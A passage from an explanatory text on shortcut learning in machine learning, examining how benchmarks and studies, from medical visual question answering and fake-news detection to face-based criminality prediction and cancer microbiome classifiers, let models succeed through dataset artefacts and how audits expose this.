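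That ratio overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would still keep 62.5% of its accuracy. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 was right 43.8% of the time without images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%. The paper's counts of correct answers also imply ratios of only 47% to 55% for Gemini 3 Pro on three of the benchmarks.

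Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on about 573,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions, it beat every leading model they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions and answer options evidently reveal a lot about the correct answers. But this model was trained extensively on the benchmark's patterns, so its score doesn't show that the other models exploited them.

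The wording of the prompt also affects the score. GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was left out without explanation. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model uses hidden patterns only when it behaves as if it had an image. Alternatively, it might just become more cautious when told that the image is missing. Either way, a benchmark designer who screens questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that it can answer without the image.

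Removing different parts of the input helps to locate the information. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes four settings: the answer options alone, the options with the question, the options with the image, and everything together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, used the same four on six sets of medical questions and averaged the results of 13 model configurations:

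| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Adding the image to the question and options raises accuracy by less than 9 points, but adding it to the options alone raises it by 14 points. The images contain useful information, but the question text often makes it redundant. Much of that text is legitimate evidence, since a doctor would also consider a patient's age and symptoms. It is a proxy only if the score is supposed to measure how well a model reads images.

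General knowledge can replace an image in the same way. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that models shown random noise still averaged 95% on questions about ordinary scenes. They did far worse on questions about scenes that contradict common sense. For example, a model can answer that a dog has four legs without using the image, but that answer is wrong if the dog in the picture has five.

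Researchers can write questions that require the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about what people infer from a picture or video at a glance, such as whether a car would fit in a gap. Models must write their own answers, which makes lucky guesses rarer. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it answered only four questions correctly on all three attempts, and it mostly succeeded on questions with two plausible answers. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes another benchmark on which six smaller models scored between 1% and 9% without images.

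### Finding out whether the full model uses the proxy

If a model succeeds on partial input that lacks the intended signal, a proxy is available, but a model with the complete input may not use it. Suppose the intended signal matches a yes-or-no label 90% of the time and an artefact matches the label 80% of the time, independently among cases with the same label. A model trained on the artefact alone is right 80% of the time. But whenever the signal and the artefact differ, the signal is more likely to be right, so the best model with the complete input is right 90% of the time and would give the same answers without the artefact.

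*Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an answer alone doesn't show whether a model ignored the image it received. A more direct test is to change the proxy, leave everything else in place and check whether the answers change.

Wang and colleagues did this for medical questions. In 306 of them, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. They used a language model to make wrong options longer or more specific, without changing the image, question or correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often. If the edits had merely made the questions harder, models should have chosen the unedited wrong options more often too. The edits may also have made the wrong options more medically plausible, so length may not explain the entire effect.

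The team also erased arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images. Some models had often mentioned the marks in their explanations but lost little accuracy without them, while others lost three to four points. A model's mention of a proxy is therefore weak evidence that its answer depends on that proxy.

Predicting court decisions is a good example of how far availability and use can differ. The UK's employment tribunals rule on disputes between workers and employers. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) used models to predict whether each of 33,158 claims would succeed, fail or have some other outcome, based on short summaries of the facts and the claim. The best model had a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes) of about 0.62, compared with about 0.51 for legal experts who read the same text.

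The summaries came from judgments that the tribunals had written after deciding, so they sometimes revealed the result. Annotators found such clues in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, and almost every model did better on those claims than on the rest. Watson and colleagues then identified 200 revealing phrases among the 5,000 three-word phrases that one model used, and tested that model in four ways:

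| Phrases available to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 0.561 |
| Revealing phrases removed from the test data | 0.609 |
| Revealing phrases removed from training and test data | 0.616 |

Removing the giveaways lowers the model's performance by less than 1.5 points, even though the second row alone could be read as showing that the model depends almost entirely on them. Both results make sense if the rest of the text contains much the same information. Some of that information may be legitimate, and some may come from revealing phrases that aren't on the list.

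The list is unreliable. A language model compiled it, and on a sample of 30 phrases its judgments matched one legal reviewer's 67% of the time and another's 53%. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the name of a type of claim and could be known before any hearing, so the 0.561 is partly legitimate prediction.

Documents written before the decision would make a cleaner test. According to Watson and colleagues, Medvedeva and colleagues tried this in 2021 with cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and their models did worse than with text from the judgments. This comparison is still flawed because early documents may lack facts that properly influenced the court.

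### When partial input reveals nothing

A dataset may still contain proxies even if a model given only part of each input does no better than chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber pointed out in 2019 that a proxy can lie in a combination of parts, none of which is informative alone. Suppose a publisher prints a red or blue dot on every picture and another beside every yes-or-no question, and the colours match when the answer is "yes" and differ when it is "no". If both colours are equally common for both answers, a model given only the picture or only the question is right half the time, but a model given both can be right every time just by comparing the dots. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data and found patterns of this kind in real language-inference datasets.

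A test can also fail because the model is too simple. One of the tribunal models used only single words, and it did no better on the claims with revealing text, so an audit using that model alone would have found no problem. Watson and colleagues think this is because the clues are phrases, such as "claimant failed to", whose words reveal little separately.

Filtering can also produce low scores on partial input. Wang and colleagues assembled 1,000 questions, screened and repaired to remove proxies. Accuracy without the image was 5.2%, far below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing among five options. A score that low suggests that the screening favoured questions that models happened to get wrong without the image.

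Asadi and colleagues used a blunter filter, deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so luck could account for much of the removal. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 was right only 15.4% of the time with the images, again below chance. Such a filter removes questions with proxies, but it also selects for questions that are hard or misleading for the models.

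### Other hospitals and other publishers

Cross-source tests can be run without knowing where the intended signal is. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 looked accurate but failed at new hospitals, and traced this to confounders in how researchers had gathered the images. Other COVID-19 models had smaller drops. In *Deep Neural Network Augments Performance of Junior Residents in Diagnosing COVID-19 Pneumonia*, the AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.859 on outside data. In *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs*, it fell from 0.925 to 0.839 on one outside collection and 0.798 on another.

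Fake-news detection is a more thoroughly examined case. Ordinary classifiers are over 99% accurate on ISOT, a popular collection of real and fake news articles. This is suspicious, because judging whether a story is true usually requires evidence from outside the text. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited the collection with both kinds of test. The 21,417 real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged, so the label also indicates the type of publisher.

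A model given only each article's subject category, and none of its text, classified every test case correctly, because real and fake articles never share a category. The Reuters name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles had exact copies in the training data. Removing the name and the copies only lowered the F1 score of a text-based model from 0.994 to 0.981. Also deleting the thousand most informative words lowered it to 0.926. The publishers' styles differ throughout, from the weekday names in Reuters reports to the "featured image" credits in the fake articles.

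Verma then changed the test data in several ways, using a simple linear model and DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model:

| Test articles | AUC, linear model | AUC, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection from ISOT | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Later articles from ISOT | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| ISOT articles in other subject categories | 0.987 | 0.965 |
| Statements from LIAR | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Testing on later articles, a common way to make an evaluation more realistic, revealed nothing here because the real articles still came from Reuters, whose style had hardly changed. On LIAR, a separate collection of political statements checked by the website PolitiFact, both models were less accurate than a rule that always answers "real".

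Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, tested a multilingual language model on pairs of collections. In one Urdu collection, the fake articles average 117 words and the real ones 35. A model trained on that collection was 93% accurate on held-out articles from it. On a second Urdu collection, where fake and real articles both average 160 to 170 words, the same model labeled 99.7% of the articles fake and was right half the time. A model trained on the second collection was 77% accurate on the first.

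Haroon concludes that the first model had learned to treat long articles as fake. The pattern of errors fits this explanation, but a model could do well on the first collection with much less help from length. Cutting every article in that collection to at most 50 words and retraining lowered the F1 score only from 0.929 to 0.922. A direct test would give the original model articles from the second collection cut to 35 words. If it relies on length, it should classify most of them as real.

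Training on ISOT and testing on another English collection gave an accuracy of about 50%, as did the reverse. Haroon attributes this partly to the publishers' styles. However, the other collection also contains Reuters articles, and a model that recognized Reuters should have identified some of those as real, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

### Why accuracy falls on new data

A drop in performance on data from a new source doesn't prove that a model relied on a proxy. The new cases may be harder, the classes may occur in different proportions, or the recordings may be noisier. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

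The effect of class proportions is the easiest to check. In Verma's test on other subject categories, only 12% of the articles were fake, compared with 46% in the random selection, and the linear model's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.81. When Verma resampled the articles to restore the original proportion, the score rose to 0.94, so most of the fall was due to class proportions rather than proxies. Verma takes the genuine loss to be the 5.2-point fall in average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones. But average precision also tends to fall when fake articles become rarer. The AUC, which doesn't depend on class proportions, fell by only 1.2 points.

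To find out whether the new cases are harder, researchers can train a second model on the new source and test it there too. Haroon trained a model to detect sarcasm in forum posts, where its F1 score was 0.788, and tested it on tweets, where it scored 0.642. That looks like a loss of almost 15 points. A model trained on tweets, however, scored only 0.688 on tweets. Most of the drop therefore reflects the difficulty of the tweets, and changing the source cost less than 5 points. (Haroon describes the reverse test, from tweets to forum posts, both as a collapse and as unfinished.)

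The same comparison would help to interpret the result on LIAR. Its statements average 18 words, while the ISOT articles average about 415, and perhaps no model could judge such short statements well from their wording. If a model trained on LIAR also had an AUC near 0.57, the ISOT models' failure on LIAR would be weak evidence of what they had learned. If its AUC were much higher, the text would contain a signal that the ISOT models had missed.

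A third comparison uses two models, only one of which could have learned the suspected proxy. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) applies it to detectors of synthetic speech. In a common training collection, real and fake recordings differ in how much silence they contain. One detector was trained on the original recordings, and another on recordings with some of the silences trimmed.

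The team then added four seconds of silence to the start of the fake test recordings, which doesn't alter the synthetic speech. A weighted error score combining missed fakes and false alarms rose from 0.004 to about 0.26 for the first detector and from 0.20 to about 0.30 for the second. Rubio and colleagues report these changes as proportions, which makes the contrast look enormous because the first detector started so close to zero. The absolute increase was still about two and a half times as large for the first detector.

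Sending the recordings through a mobile-phone codec, which compresses and distorts speech, affected the detectors much more equally, raising their costs by 81% and 68%. Ordinary distribution change should harm both models, while losing a proxy should mainly harm the model that learned it. The comparison is imperfect because the second detector was also trained with extra noise, echoes and simulated codecs.

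A model can also keep its accuracy on new data and still rely on a proxy. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at other hospitals isn't enough, because the same proxies may work there.

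## Audits of how the data were made

When outside data contain the same proxy, or nobody has suitable outside data, researchers can trace how each case got into the original dataset: who took the photograph and with what equipment, which programs processed the file, and who decided on the label. The paper's methods section often contains enough information to do this. If every "yes" came from one place and every "no" from another, a model can label every case correctly by recognizing the place.

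### Criminality from faces

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images*, trained four kinds of classifier to tell criminals from non-criminals in identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men. The best, a neural network, was right 89.5% of the time and had an AUC of 0.95. Labelling every man "non-criminal" would have been right 61% of the time. Hashemi and Hall (2020), in *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, reported 97% accuracy on 10,000 photographs, half of them labelled "criminal".

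Bowyer and colleagues compared the two papers' descriptions of their data. In Hashemi and Hall's dataset, the two classes differed in almost every aspect of how the pictures were made:

| | Labelled "criminal" | Labelled "non-criminal" |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A US government collection of mugshots | Five research collections of faces |
| Photography | Printed photographs, digitized with one model of camera | Live people, various cameras |
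| File format | PNG, which keeps every detail | JPG, which discards some |
| Colour | Grey from the start | Colour, which the researchers converted to grey |
| Share of men | 96% | 75% |

The researchers cropped the faces and made all the images greyscale and the same size, but this doesn't necessarily remove the traces of a camera or file format. A camera's sensor, for example, leaves a faint noise pattern that forensic examiners use to identify the camera, and neural networks can learn to do the same. A model could also have used the imbalance between the sexes, since a rule that called every man a criminal and every woman a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

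Hashemi and Hall mentioned the differences in camera, lighting and resolution, but thought these might have helped the classifier only slightly. Bowyer and colleagues consider it far more likely that the classifier used only these differences. While their critique was under review, either Hashemi or Hall told Bowyer's group that the pair had agreed with the journal to retract the classifier paper.

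Bowyer and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,721 mugshots from the same government collection and 1,721 press photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They reduced each picture to counts of edge directions in small patches, and trained a support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier, on 60% of the pictures. It classified 95.86% of the rest correctly. They then gave it 689 portraits from FERET, another research collection, whose subjects presumably had few or no convictions. It labelled 63% of them as criminals.

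The 95.86% accuracy shows how easily a model can separate two collections, but the people in them may also differ in age, sex and expression. The FERET result is more informative, because a classifier that had learned a real facial sign of criminality should have labelled almost none of those people criminals. FERET's posed portraits probably look more like mugshots than press photographs do. Neither result comes from Hashemi and Hall's network, and Labeled Faces in the Wild wasn't one of the five collections they listed. The experiment therefore makes their 97% accuracy unsurprising, but it doesn't prove what their network had learned.

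Studies of human judgement have had the same flaw. Valla and colleagues found that people could sometimes tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, but the criminals' photographs were mugshots and the others showed students on campus. Bowyer and colleagues report that a later study, which took all its photographs from one source, found accuracy only a little above chance.

### Wu and Zhang's defence

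The Chinese study used "criminal" photographs of 730 men. Police had published 330 of them as pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400. Wu and Zhang collected the 1,126 "non-criminal" photographs from the internet with an automated program. They cropped each face, converted it to greyscale, gave all the images the same distribution of brightness and removed traces of file compression.

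Wu and Zhang's *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* confirms the main problem. The criminals' photographs were ordinary government identity portraits, while most of the non-criminals' were portraits that organizations such as law firms and estate agencies had taken for their websites. Wu and Zhang also acknowledge that they couldn't control for socioeconomic status, and expect that accuracy would have been lower if they had.

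They defend the result mainly with tests from the original paper. When they assigned the labels at random, average accuracy fell to 48%, which they interpret as proof that the two groups of faces are intrinsically separable. The test is good evidence against overfitting, but a classifier that relied only on recognizing government portraits would also have failed on random labels, so the test can't show whether the faces or the photography made the two sets separable.

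In another test, Wu and Zhang added visible noise to the images to mask any trace of the camera. The network's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.9%. They treat this as a sign of robustness, but the network lost 44% of its advantage over always answering "non-criminal". The noise could have hidden either camera traces or real facial detail.

The best evidence against a purely technical explanation comes from landmarks, the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Three classifiers that used only these positions were between 79% and 84% accurate without added noise, and between 77% and 79% with the most noise. A person's expression moves these points, and the distance to the camera changes the apparent proportions of a face. Sensor noise and file formats are unlikely to move the points by much.

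Facial expression could explain one of the largest differences that Wu and Zhang found. The angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was about 0.7 standard deviations smaller among the "criminals". Smiling widens the mouth and increases this angle, so critics suggested that the classifier was detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composite "non-criminal" faces, only somewhat more relaxed expressions. The study had controlled for obvious expressions but not faint ones.

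That answer supports much of the criticism, because a man posing for his law firm's website has a reason to look relaxed that a man posing for an identity card doesn't.

Wu and Zhang also photographed ten students four times each in different surroundings. They report that the classifications were consistent more than 83% of the time, but they don't report how many of the students the classifiers labelled criminal. That number would have served the same purpose as the FERET test.

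Two other parts of the reply don't address the validity of the result. One is a calculation of how many of the men flagged by the classifier would actually be criminals. If 0.36% of men are criminals, and the classifier flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, only 4.4% of the men it flags are criminals. This is a good reason not to use the classifier, but the calculation assumes that the 89% measures the detection of criminals, which the critics dispute.

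The other is Wu and Zhang's statement that they only wanted to know whether machines can acquire humanlike first impressions of faces. They would have needed people's impressions as labels to test this. They used police records instead, and concluded in the original paper that classifiers can reliably infer criminality.

Wu and Zhang could have run a better check on the police photographs by training a classifier to separate the 330 published pictures from the 400 that the city police supplied. All of these men had the label "criminal", so success would have suggested that a model can recognize where a photograph came from.

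### What "criminal" means and how to test it

Bowyer and colleagues argue that better photographs wouldn't solve the problem. They imagine five pictures of one person: before any thought of crime, after deciding to commit one, after committing it, while serving the sentence, and after release. Someone must decide which picture is the first to be labelled "criminal". Labelling all five criminal implies that people are born criminal and that it shows in their faces. Starting with the second picture implies that the intention changes the face, starting with the third that the crime does, and starting with the fourth that the conviction does. Bowyer and colleagues find none of these believable. The correct label could also depend on where a person lives, because United States federal law prohibits marijuana but some states permit it.

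This is a strong argument against criminality as a lasting trait that a face could display, but it doesn't rule out that faces carry information about convictions. Whether a court has convicted someone by a certain date is a definite fact, and it correlates with visible characteristics such as sex, since most convicted people are men. A model could therefore predict convictions better than chance in the general population without detecting a criminal nature. Wu and Zhang removed the effect of sex by studying only men, but poverty could still affect both a man's appearance and his chance of being convicted.

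Neither study consistently based its labels on convictions. Wanted suspects made up 45% of Wu and Zhang's "criminals". The other study used American mugshots, which police take when they arrest people, some of whom turn out to be innocent. Bowyer and colleagues found that the words "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" never appear in the mugshot collection's documentation. Nobody could verify that the people labeled non-criminal had never committed a crime.

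Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper that claims to predict labels from images if images with different labels come entirely from different sources. They give an example from research on recognizing relatives. In a popular dataset of parents and children, both faces in each related pair came from the same photograph. Lopez and colleagues found that comparing the colours of two pictures identified relatives better than several published algorithms did.

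Reviewers could apply this rule without new experiments, but it covers only complete overlap between source and label. If two sources of equal size had 90% and 10% positive cases, a paper would pass even though a model could reach 90% accuracy by recognizing the source.

Bowyer and colleagues suggest that researchers who still want to test whether faces reveal criminality use identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record. They could also crop two people from one group photograph, such as a sports team's, choosing someone with a record and the most similar-looking person without one. An independent organization could hold the test images and limit the number of attempts, so that nobody could keep adjusting a model until it did well on them.

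Comparing two people in the same group photograph is a better design than comparing identical twins. Both people were photographed by the same camera on the same day, whereas one twin's picture might come from the police and the other's from a family album. Identical twins also share the genes that shape their faces, so comparing them can only reveal differences that arise during life. If an inherited facial feature went with crime, as the 19th-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso believed, the comparison would miss it.

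### Autism from retinal photographs

Kim and colleagues reported a perfect AUC for autism. The autistic children came from a hospital's psychiatry department and the others from its eye department, so the study breaks the proposed rule if "source" means a department, but not if it means a hospital.

The researchers kept data from both of a child's eyes together in either the training set or the test set, which rules out one common kind of leakage. They also excluded children with eye diseases that could alter the retina, tried different proportions of training and test data, and trained separate models for younger children. None of these steps removes differences between the departments.

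Cropping off the text panels was more relevant. But if the panels were rare on the autistic children's pictures, the two sets probably went through different software or export settings. Those settings may also have changed the sharpness and colour of the rest of the image, even if both departments used the same camera model.

Kim and colleagues put more weight on the test in which the AUC stayed at 1.00 with most of the image erased. They made a heatmap of the areas that seemed to matter to the model, then blacked out the least important parts in steps of 5%. The remaining area was mostly the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They took this as support for a biological explanation because earlier reports had described thinner nerve fibre layers.

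A difference in colour or sharpness would also be detectable in a small patch. The researchers could have separated these explanations by erasing the disc and keeping a patch from the edge of the retina. If the AUC had stayed at 1.00, the anatomy of the disc could not have been the whole explanation. The model's response to the complete image determined which parts were erased, so the shape of the remaining patch might have contained some information about its original answer.

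Label errors are another reason for doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the 479 comparison children, or about five, were autistic but undiagnosed. A flawless autism detector would flag those five, and the study would count those results as mistakes that a model recognizing the department would not make. This is only weak evidence, because each test set had about 144 children and could easily have contained none of the five.

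The source of the comparison group could matter for reasons unrelated to cameras. Children whose retinal photographs are in an eye department's files usually had some reason to go there. One possible reason, short sight, can change the appearance of the optic disc, and the paper doesn't list it among its exclusions.

So far, the department is a suspected confounder. To show that it explains the result, someone would have to establish that the department is linked to the label, that the photographs reveal the department, and that the model relies on this information. The paper establishes the link to the label, and the panels make it plausible that the photographs reveal the department, at least for the original files. The paper does not settle whether the model relies on this information.

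A small experiment might show whether the model relies on the department where a photograph was taken. Researchers could photograph 20 non-autistic children with the equipment and settings used for the autistic group and run the existing model on the pictures. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance that it would misclassify three or more of them would be about one in a thousand. If it labelled most of them autistic, the likely explanation would be the department or something connected with it. For the reverse test, researchers could run the model on photographs of autistic children already in the eye department's files.

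Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study that gives some independent support for a real signal. It found a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.91, but its main comparison included only 23 matched pairs, so the confidence intervals reach down to 0.76 and 0.71. Everyone was photographed with the same type of camera, although the autistic participants came from special schools and the others from the community.

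Others have since made similar claims. Smithsonian Magazine's *This High Schooler Developed an AI Tool to Diagnose Autism and ADHD* describes RetinaMind, a student's program that diagnoses both conditions from retinal images. The article attributes the program's ability to subtle patterns that are too complex for people to recognize. Networks that predict sex from the retina may well work this way. But a faint difference between two cameras is also a subtle pattern that people can't recognize, so the explanation doesn't help to determine whether the program is detecting autism or a proxy.

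Research on autism and faces shows that an audit of the labels can be enough on its own to discredit a result. In 2019, Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children from websites about autism and published them as a dataset, with half labelled autistic. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* found at least 90 publications that cite a version of it. Springer Nature judged the dataset unreliable and unethically collected, and decided to retract 38 publications that used it. Nobody knows who the children are, so nobody can check their diagnoses. Even a network that predicted these labels perfectly would provide no good evidence about autism, whatever features it used.

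### Cancer types from microbial DNA

In the cancer case, other researchers could find out why the classifiers were so accurate because they had access to the data at each stage of processing. Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, looked for traces of microbes in The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American collection of genetic data from 33 types of cancer. They reported that most major types had their own microbial signature, in tumours and even in blood. Most of their classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate.

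Sequencing machines produce millions of short stretches of DNA or RNA called reads. Almost all the reads from a tumour are human. Poore and colleagues took the reads that hadn't matched the human genome and compared them with a database of microbes. They counted the matches for each genus (a group of related species), adjusted the counts to remove differences between laboratories, and trained classifiers on the adjusted counts.

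Gihawi, Ge and colleagues became suspicious of cancer microbiome findings because many classifiers relied on microbes that were implausible in a human tumour, including some known only from extreme environments. They found two errors in the data analysis, which they report in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023).

The first problem was that most of the supposed microbial reads were human. Standard software fails to match some human reads to the human genome, and Gihawi and colleagues found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million such reads per sample in the three cancer types they checked. Many draft bacterial genomes contain stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The microbial database included such drafts but not the human genome, so the leftover human reads matched bacteria. Poore and colleagues had counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads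 per bladder cancer sample, but Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

Gihawi and colleagues confirmed this explanation on one tumour. When they compared its reads with *Streptococcus* genomes alone, about 1.43 million read pairs matched. When they added the human genome to the database and changed nothing else, the number fell to 10,792.

This error alone might not stop a classifier from recognizing cancer. Cancers differ in their mutations and active genes, so human reads could contain real information about a tumour. But those reads would be a proxy, because the intended signal was microbial.

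The second error put the label into the data. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from a virus called *Hepandensovirus*. None of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer contained it, but after the adjustment, 71 of them had exactly the same value for it, 3.078874655. Only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. A classifier could therefore find 90% of these adrenal cancers with one simple rule based on this value.

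To test how well a classifier could perform using only such values, Gihawi and colleagues selected genera and samples for which every original count was zero. A classifier trained on those counts could do no better than chance. They then replaced each zero with its adjusted value and ran Poore and colleagues' code on 12,803 tumours. Across the 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity was 0.90. In 14 cases, the classifier's AUC was at least as high as the published one's.

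All of that accuracy came from the adjustment. Gihawi and colleagues don't know exactly what went wrong in it. Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) point out in their reply, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, that the adjustment method never received the cancer types.

The method could still have revealed the cancer types indirectly. Suppose it adjusts the values from each sequencing centre by a different amount. Zeros from different centres then become different numbers, and if the centres handled different mixtures of cancers, these numbers help to predict the cancer type. This is one possible mechanism, but nobody has shown that it produced the values Gihawi and colleagues found.

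Sepich-Poore and colleagues tested the adjustment by training separate classifiers for each sequencing centre. The original and adjusted counts gave equivalent AUCs, and the classifiers relied on similar genera. The team concluded that the adjustment had introduced no systematic bias. But if the adjustment had marked each centre with its own value, all the zeros within one centre would have stayed equal. The marks could then have helped a classifier only when it used samples from several centres together, as in the 2020 analysis.

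The test shows that the original counts predict cancer type within a centre, but those counts included the misassigned human reads, so the result isn't yet evidence of microbes. Sepich-Poore and colleagues estimated that human DNA contaminated only about 1% of the genomes in their databases. But 1% of the roughly 60,000 genomes in the larger database is about 600, and those could match many of the millions of leftover human reads.

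They also complained that the reanalysis used a more complete human genome that didn't exist at the time of the original work. This is a fair defence of the researchers, but it doesn't affect whether the counts were right. Their reply is stronger where it presents a new analysis, with cleaner databases and more thorough removal of human reads, that again found differences between cancer types. Some microbial signal may therefore exist, but this wouldn't justify the accuracies reported in 2020.

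*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024) reports that other papers had cited it 610 times by then, and that the study had been central to the founding of the company Micronoma. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that Rob Knight, who led the research, said through a university spokesperson that the retraction was warranted but the main conclusions were true.

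*Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, a larger recount by some of the critics, supports their view of the size of the first error. It covers 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer and finds that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. At least a dozen other studies had used those counts. In one of them, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had predicted patients' survival and response to drugs. Their *Retraction Note* explains that they withdrew the paper because they couldn't reproduce the results when they repeated the analysis with updated methods.

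### What an audit can establish without retraining

If the records give the source and label of every case, an auditor can calculate how accurate a model could be by recognizing the source and nothing else. The best such model gives each source's more common label to all of its cases. Suppose three clinics supplied 1,000 images:

| Clinic | Positive | Negative | Correct if the model gives the more common label |
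|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 60 | 240 |
| B | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| C | 250 | 250 | 250 |

The total is 640, so a model could reach 64% accuracy by recognizing the clinic alone. That could fully explain a reported accuracy of 62%, but at most part of an accuracy of 85%. The same calculation gives 100% for both studies of criminality and for the retinal study, so the source alone could explain any accuracy they reported.

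Breaking the data down further, for example by scanner or year as well as clinic, can raise this figure but never lower it. An audit that finds only a weak link between source and label may therefore have missed a stronger link to some detail of the source that nobody recorded.

Auditors can also determine what a label records, such as an arrest instead of a conviction, and whether the values in a dataset match the raw measurements. Gihawi and colleagues could see without training a model that the adjusted *Hepandensovirus* values couldn't reflect the amount of virus in the samples, but they had to train new classifiers to learn that such values were enough to reproduce most of the published accuracy.

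Records alone can't show whether a model can detect the source from the input, whether a particular model uses it, or how accurate a model would be without it. Hashemi and Hall's network might have learned some real difference between the faces in addition to the cameras and file formats, and no description of the photographs could rule that out. Testing this would require photographs of both groups from the same source.

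## Sexual orientation, politics and personality from faces

Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation from Facial Images*, avoided the worst flaw of the criminality studies. Their main dataset, 35,326 photographs of gay and straight people, came from a single American dating website, so a model couldn't separate the groups by recognizing which collection a picture came from. Everyone in it was white, and each person was labeled by the sex of the partner they were looking for.

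The pair cropped each face and used VGGFace, a network built to recognize the same person in different photographs, to turn it into about 4,000 numbers. They compressed these numbers and fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to estimate the probability that the person was gay. With one photograph per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photographs, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges shown the same kind of pictures scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

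### How many flagged people would be gay

These figures are AUCs, though news reports often presented them as percentages of correct answers. An AUC measures how often the model rates the gay person as more likely to be gay when it compares one gay person with one straight person. Outside the experiment, nobody supplies such pairs, and straight people greatly outnumber gay people.

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, work through an example in which 4% of people are gay and a classifier correctly labels 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. The share of flagged people who are gay is

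0.04 × 0.9 / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.27

so the classifier is wrong about nearly three quarters of the people it flags.

The single-photograph result for men is weaker than that. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a model with an AUC of 0.81 can classify 73% of each group correctly at a suitable cut-off. Among 1,000 men, 40 of them gay, it would flag about 29 gay men and 257 straight men, so only about one in ten flagged men would be gay.

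In *Author Note*, an online reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang point out that someone using the model could flag far fewer people. They imagine 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay, and an AUC of 0.91. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, compared with seven in a random hundred, and nine of the top ten are gay. This is a fair answer, though it requires about five photographs of each person.

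They are less careful with another objection, that calling everyone straight would be right 93% of the time. They accept that this beats their best model's "accuracy of 91%", but the 91% is an AUC, which can't be compared directly with a share of correct answers.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on what the model detects, so the same base rate would apply to a classifier that used only glasses and beards.

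### The inference to hormones

Wang and Kosinski also argued that the model relied largely on fixed facial features. They claimed that gay men's faces were on average more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces more masculine than straight women's. They connected this to prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex attraction to unusual exposure to male hormones in the womb. The same hormones shape the face, so the theory predicts that gay people will tend to have gender-atypical faces.

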